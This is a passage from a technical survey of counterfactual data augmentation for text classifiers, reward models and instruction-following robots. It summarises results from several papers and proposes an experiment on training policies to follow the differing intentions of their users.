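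When the edited reviews are added to the training data, the words left unchanged appear in both a positive and a negative review, so they stop predicting the verdict. A simple model trained only on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Adding the edited reviews removed both associations.

The table gives the accuracy of a model that looks only at word frequencies and of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

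| Training reviews | Word model, original reviews | Word model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

With the same amount of training data, including edited reviews lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on ordinary reviews and raised it by 9.0 points on edited ones. But the same kind of worker wrote the edited reviews for training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning how those workers write. Product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp and posts from Twitter are a better test of transfer. Across these three sources and five types of model, training with edits gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of original reviews in 14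 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, was 85.1% with edits and 80.0% without.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited examples from SNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a *hypothesis* follows from a *premise*, contradicts it or does neither. This task is closer to intention pairs, because whether a hypothesis is true can depend on the premise, much as whether a summary is right can depend on whether it is for an auditor or the public. In the original data, a model that never saw the premise got 69.0% of the answers right, because the hypotheses contained clues. The same kind of model trained only on edited pairs got 32.4%, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer.

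### Against the same amount of ordinary data

The results on SNLI didn't carry over as well. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 1,700 original SNLI examples and their edited versions, 8,300 in all. They trained other copies on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples and tested all of them on MNLI, which uses the same task with text from ten other sources. The model trained with edited examples did no better than those trained on ordinary ones. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did help, but so did adding ordinary examples.

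Counterfactual training hurt performance on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase introduces a negation without changing the answer. The model trained with edits did worse than both the model trained on ordinary data and the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

A minimally edited copy adds little new language. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the augmented data and 60,200 in the same amount of ordinary data. They also argue that people take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so editing doesn't save time to make up for the lost variety. Language models can now write both kinds cheaply, but comparing them at equal size is still just as important.

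Later experiments left the question open. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, compared equal amounts of data on both tasks and found that edits usually helped, except with one older type of model on the inference task. They suggest that edits work better for reviews because a review's verdict depends on relatively few features, so the editors change most of them. In the inference task, whether one sentence follows from another can depend on almost anything in either sentence.

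### What happens to features nobody edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example of how counterfactual training can fail to carry over to new cases. A premise says that two children are eating a pizza. An editor replaces "eating" with "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", which changes the answer from true to false. From this pair alone, a model learns that the verb matters, but the word "two" looks irrelevant because it occurs with both answers. The model may then fail when another example changes "two" to "three". The paper uses a small mathematical model to show when this problem outweighs the benefit of the training.

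Their model predicts a label y, which is 1 or −1, from a weighted sum of features. Each feature is y times a fixed number, plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. *Robust* features keep the same relation to the label everywhere, while *spurious* features may not. An editor reverses the label by reversing some of the robust features and changes nothing else.

Write μ₁ for the averages of the robust features that the editor changes, μ₂ for those of the other robust features and μ_s for those of the spurious ones, all when y = 1. Joshi and He set |μ₁|² + |μ₂|² = 1 and |μ_s|² = 1. The quantity a = |μ₁|² is then the share of the robust signal that the edits reach. With unlimited data, fitting by least squares gives these weights:

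| Model | Edited robust features | Unedited robust features | Spurious features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | μ₁/2 | μ₂/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on ordinary data | μ₁/3 | μ₂/3 | μ_s/3 | 1/6 |
| Trained with edits | μ₁/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 | (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) |

The error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the ideal model's, in new cases where the spurious features are pure noise. Editing removes the weight on the spurious features, as intended, but it also removes the weight on the robust features that weren't edited, because both then occur equally often with each label.

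If the edits reach 80% of the robust signal, the error falls from 0.17 to 0.06, but if they reach only 30%, it rises to 0.27. The break-even point is a = 1/2. Joshi and He put it at about 0.77, but their calculation omits the correlation between the two groups of robust features, which are correlated because both depend on the label. The correction doesn't affect their conclusion that editing too few features can be worse than editing none.

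The break-even point also depends on how badly the spurious features mislead. If they pointed the wrong way in new cases, instead of being noise, the ordinary model's error would be 7/18, or about 0.39. Edits would then help if they reached more than an eighth of the robust signal. A developer who knows that a policy follows a misleading keyword therefore has more to gain from narrow pairs than one trying to improve a policy that already works fairly well.

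### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He found the same pattern in real data. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The table shows the model's accuracy on new examples of three edit types.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
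| With inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| With replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with new insertions but considerably hurt performance elsewhere. Training on phrase replacements, a broader kind of edit that includes many single-word changes, carried over better. When the researchers kept the total at 1,400 examples but spread the edits over more types, accuracy on MNLI rose.

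The harm also shrank when edits made up a smaller part of the data. When 10% of a set of 7,000 examples were edits, the model trained on insertions did as well on changed negation as the model trained on ordinary examples. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, and training on replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including by 1.7 points on negation and 11.8 points on replaced phrases. So it makes sense to mix intention pairs with plenty of ordinary requests.

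Edits can also create new clues. People often make a hypothesis false by inserting "not", and the edited SNLI data linked negation to contradiction even more strongly than the original data. On MNLI examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with the edits and 63.3% without them.

Suppose every intention pair for the inspection report changes only the reader, from the auditor to the public. Some requests also mention a purpose, such as reassuring residents or letting them compare lead levels with the legal limit. If the purpose stays the same within each pair while the right summary changes, the purpose looks as irrelevant as "two" did in the example about the children. When a real client then asks for a public notice so that residents can check the lead levels, the policy may leave out the figures they need. The developer could counter this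 by adding pairs that keep the public as the reader and change only the purpose.

A language model has learned a lot about purposes before this training starts, so it probably wouldn't ignore them completely. But the more it has already learned, the less it can gain from counterfactual pairs. Joshi and He found that training on the full set of edit types changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

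### More varied edits, and worse ones

Other work also supports variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews freely instead of making the smallest possible change. In some settings, these rewrites trained better classifiers than edits made by hand. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) used language models to write new question-and-answer pairs for training a small question-answering model. The smaller model improved on datasets from other sources, especially when the new questions differed more from the originals in wording and meaning.

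But looser edits make it harder to change only the intention. A developer who wants both variety and control could make small edits to a wide range of requests and change different kinds of intention in different pairs.

Changing the training method can recover some of the generalisation lost when edits are narrow. Fan and colleagues treat the original and edited examples as two environments, and penalise a classifier if rescaling its output differently in each would improve it. They also compare the representations of a sentence's original and edited versions, and penalise differences in the part that doesn't affect the prediction. RoBERTa's average accuracy on MNLI rose from 71.0% to 72.7%.

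Training on bad edits can be worse than training on none. In the same study, RoBERTa averaged 90.3% on reviews from other sources after training on original reviews alone, and 91.6% when the data included edits by people. With two sets of edits from older automatic methods, it averaged 81.6% and 83.8%. Edit quality still matters with newer methods. *Macro* (2026) compared several sources of edits for two text-classification datasets. Only its own edits improved accuracy on both, while another method's edits lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

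All of these classifiers are small by current standards. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received little attention.

### Better and worse answers for a reward model

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used edited answers to stop reward models from relying on length, formatting and other superficial features. In their method, Crome, a language model identifies which attributes make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

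Crome also adds *neutral* pairs. It takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that neither is of any use, and labels them as a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ].

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that gives extra points for long answers, whatever the question, would often get a higher penalty, even if the developer didn't know in advance that length was the problem.

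The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between a better and a worse response. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two responses directly scored 81.2% with ordinary training and 87.8% with Crome. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other questions, scored 82.5% and is the fairer baseline because the ordinary model trained on less data. Across three base models, each trained in two ways, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's.

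Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult chat comparisons, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six cases, by up to 3.3 points. On a benchmark that paraphrases responses or adds irrelevant material to them, the 9-billion-parameter model did better with Crome on 21 of 23 types of change, none of which had been part of its training.

Removing the neutral pairs made Crome less accurate on both benchmarks. Every type of neutral pair the researchers tried, including simple paraphrases, was better than none. Training on edits that should change a score therefore seems to work better alongside edits that shouldn't, which supports combining intention pairs with irrelevant pairs.

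Crome always treats a more accurate answer as better, so the reward model never has to reverse a preference because a different person is asking. Teaching it to do that requires changing the request as well as the response, as Pitis and colleagues do in their reversed pairs. The developer could still borrow Crome's neutral pairs by attaching both summaries of the inspection report to an unrelated request, such as one for directions to the site, and labelling them as a tie. This would discourage a general preference for figures.

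### Using edits to find unreliable training examples

Edits can also show which training examples are teaching a reward model the wrong lesson. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, take the response that people preferred in each comparison and strip out superficial features, for example by removing headings or repeated sentences. If this greatly reduces its lead over the rejected response, the model is probably relying on those features. Let s be the average change in the lead, plus an extra penalty whenever the other response overtakes it. The example then gets the weight

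w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If removing the headings cuts a lead from 1.0 to 0.6, s is 0.4 and the example counts for 0.6 of its normal weight. The researchers recompute the weights throughout training because the model's habits change.

Two Qwen3 models were trained on a public preference dataset and tested on RM-Bench. In its hardest comparisons, the worse response has the more impressive style. The 4-billion-parameter model got 41.3% of these right with ordinary training, which is below chance, and 50.0% with the weights. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. On the easiest comparisons, where style favours the better response, accuracy hardly changed. The gains were also smaller on two other benchmarks, at 0.1 to 2.6 points overall.

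Also training directly on the stripped responses made the results worse. For the smaller model, the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, depending on how much weight these pairs had. That is still above the 71.9% for ordinary training, so it doesn't contradict the success of Crome's neutral pairs. The rules for stripping responses may sometimes remove useful content, which does more harm when the model trains on the stripped responses than when they only affect a weight.

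The timing of the weight calculation mattered more. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered overall accuracy on RM-Bench to 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training and 73.1% for the full method. At that point the reward model has barely begun to learn preferences, so its behavior can't show which shortcuts it will take later.

A developer could use irrelevant pairs in the same way, to find cases where a grader's preference depends on the inspector's name or the wording of the request. But reweighting can't supply cases that are missing from the data. For example, if every request for a public notice in the data contains the word "website", reweighting can't add one without it.

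### New instructions for scenes a robot has already seen

The closest parallel to a policy that ignores its principal is a robot that guesses its task from the scene instead of following the instruction. The LIBERO-CF tests showed that robots can learn to do this. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent it by adding new instructions for familiar scenes to the training data.

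The data came from recordings of robots driving indoors and outdoors. A program divided each recording into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward", according to how the robot had moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at the images and wrote instructions that described what the robot had done. Then, at the points where the command changed, it proposed something else the robot could have done. For example, where a robot had turned right towards a hallway, Gemini could propose going to a door on the left, with "turn left" as the matching command.

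The new instruction also needs a matching movement. Glossop and colleagues trained a small policy to carry out only the simple commands, which is much easier to learn because the image rarely shows whether the command was "left" or "right". Given the image and the new command, the small policy produced an eight-step movement, which became an alternative ending to the recording. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the real movements and 86,000 alternative ones. They didn't generate new images, so the training data didn't show where an alternative ending would have led.

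The reasoning behind the method uses conditional mutual information, here between the movement m and the instruction ℓ, given the image o. If c is the simple command that describes the movement, then

I(m; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o),

where H is the uncertainty about the command. The inequality holds because the command is only a summary of the movement, and a summary can't contain more information about the instruction than the movement itself does.

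At a junction where every recording turns right, the image alone determines the command, so H(c | o) and the lower bound are both zero. If the developer adds an equal number of left turns, each with an instruction that makes the direction clear, the bound rises to 1 bit. If the instructions indicate the wrong direction one time in ten, the bound is only 0.53 bits. The method therefore needs several different commands for each scene and an instruction that clearly determines each one. The same reasoning applies to pairing every inspection report with both readers.

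Glossop and colleagues describe the link between the bound and their method as heuristic. The bound concerns the training data and doesn't guarantee that a policy will use the information. It also has the same weakness as an information reward, since pairing each instruction with the opposite movement would score just as well.

### How much the robots improved

The researchers tested the model with 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and outdoors, with five attempts at each. They report a 27% improvement over the same model trained without the alternative endings. The individual results add up to a larger gap, with 68 successes in 135 attempts (50%) compared with 23 (17%). A third approach, in which an older Gemini model chose simple commands while the robot was driving, succeeded 26 times, so access to a model that understands the scene doesn't explain the benefit by itself.

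Four pairs of instructions differed only in direction, such as passing to the left or right of a chair. These are the closest equivalent to intention pairs. Across three of the pairs, the model trained with alternative endings succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts and the other model in 2. In the fourth pair, which involved a pillar, the model trained with alternative endings succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts and the other model in all 10. Each instruction had so few attempts that the overall gain is much more reliable than the result for any single instruction.

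Glossop and colleagues also trained a robot arm to pick up and place objects. When the scene contained only the objects needed for the task, the arm succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts when trained with the alternative instructions and 32 when trained without them. When there were other objects on the table, the individual results add up to 32 successes with the alternative instructions and 19 without them. As expected from how the method works, the alternative instructions helped mainly when the image didn't reveal the task.

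These gains came despite errors in the new training data. Human judges found only about 70% of the new instructions and movements fully correct, and the errors were often movements that would have caused a collision. However, the standard model trained on fewer examples, so some of the improvement could come from having more data. The tests also used new places and objects but mostly the same kinds of movement, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of instruction.

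### The missing comparison

In text, reward models and robots, counterfactual edits help most where an old shortcut gives the wrong answer, and have less effect where it gives the right one. Models trained on a narrow set of edits learn little that applies beyond them, and careless edits introduce new clues that models can use as shortcuts.

None of these experiments rewards a policy for serving principals who want different things. In text classification, the sentences themselves determine the answer. The reward models learn one standard of quality, and the robots copy movements instead of learning from a grader. The robots' instructions are always explicit, so their results provide little evidence about latent intentions. The experiment with preference-reversal data comes closer, but it didn't isolate the effect of the reversals.

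A better test would train copies of one policy on equal numbers of cases, with the same grader and the same number of sampled responses. Suppose a developer defines eight kinds of intention for the inspection report, such as who will read the summary, what decision it should support and whether it will be translated. One copy would train on ordinary requests. Another would train on a mixture of ordinary requests and pairs of cases that differ only in the intended reader. Further copies would replace those pairs with the same number of pairs spread over seven of the eight kinds, and each copy would leave out a different kind.

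The developer would then measure each copy's intention sensitivity on kinds of pairs it had not seen. If the copy trained on varied pairs did better than the one trained on ordinary requests, it would have learned something about following intentions in general. If the copy trained on reader pairs did worse than the ordinary one, it would have the problem that Joshi and He describe. The test should also include irrelevant pairs, because a policy that had only become more sensitive to any change in the prompt could score higher on some new intentions.

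The number of kinds limits the precision of this test more than the number of runs does. If the gain in sensitivity varies between kinds with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for an average over eight kinds is about ±0.13, no matter how many reports the developer uses for each kind.
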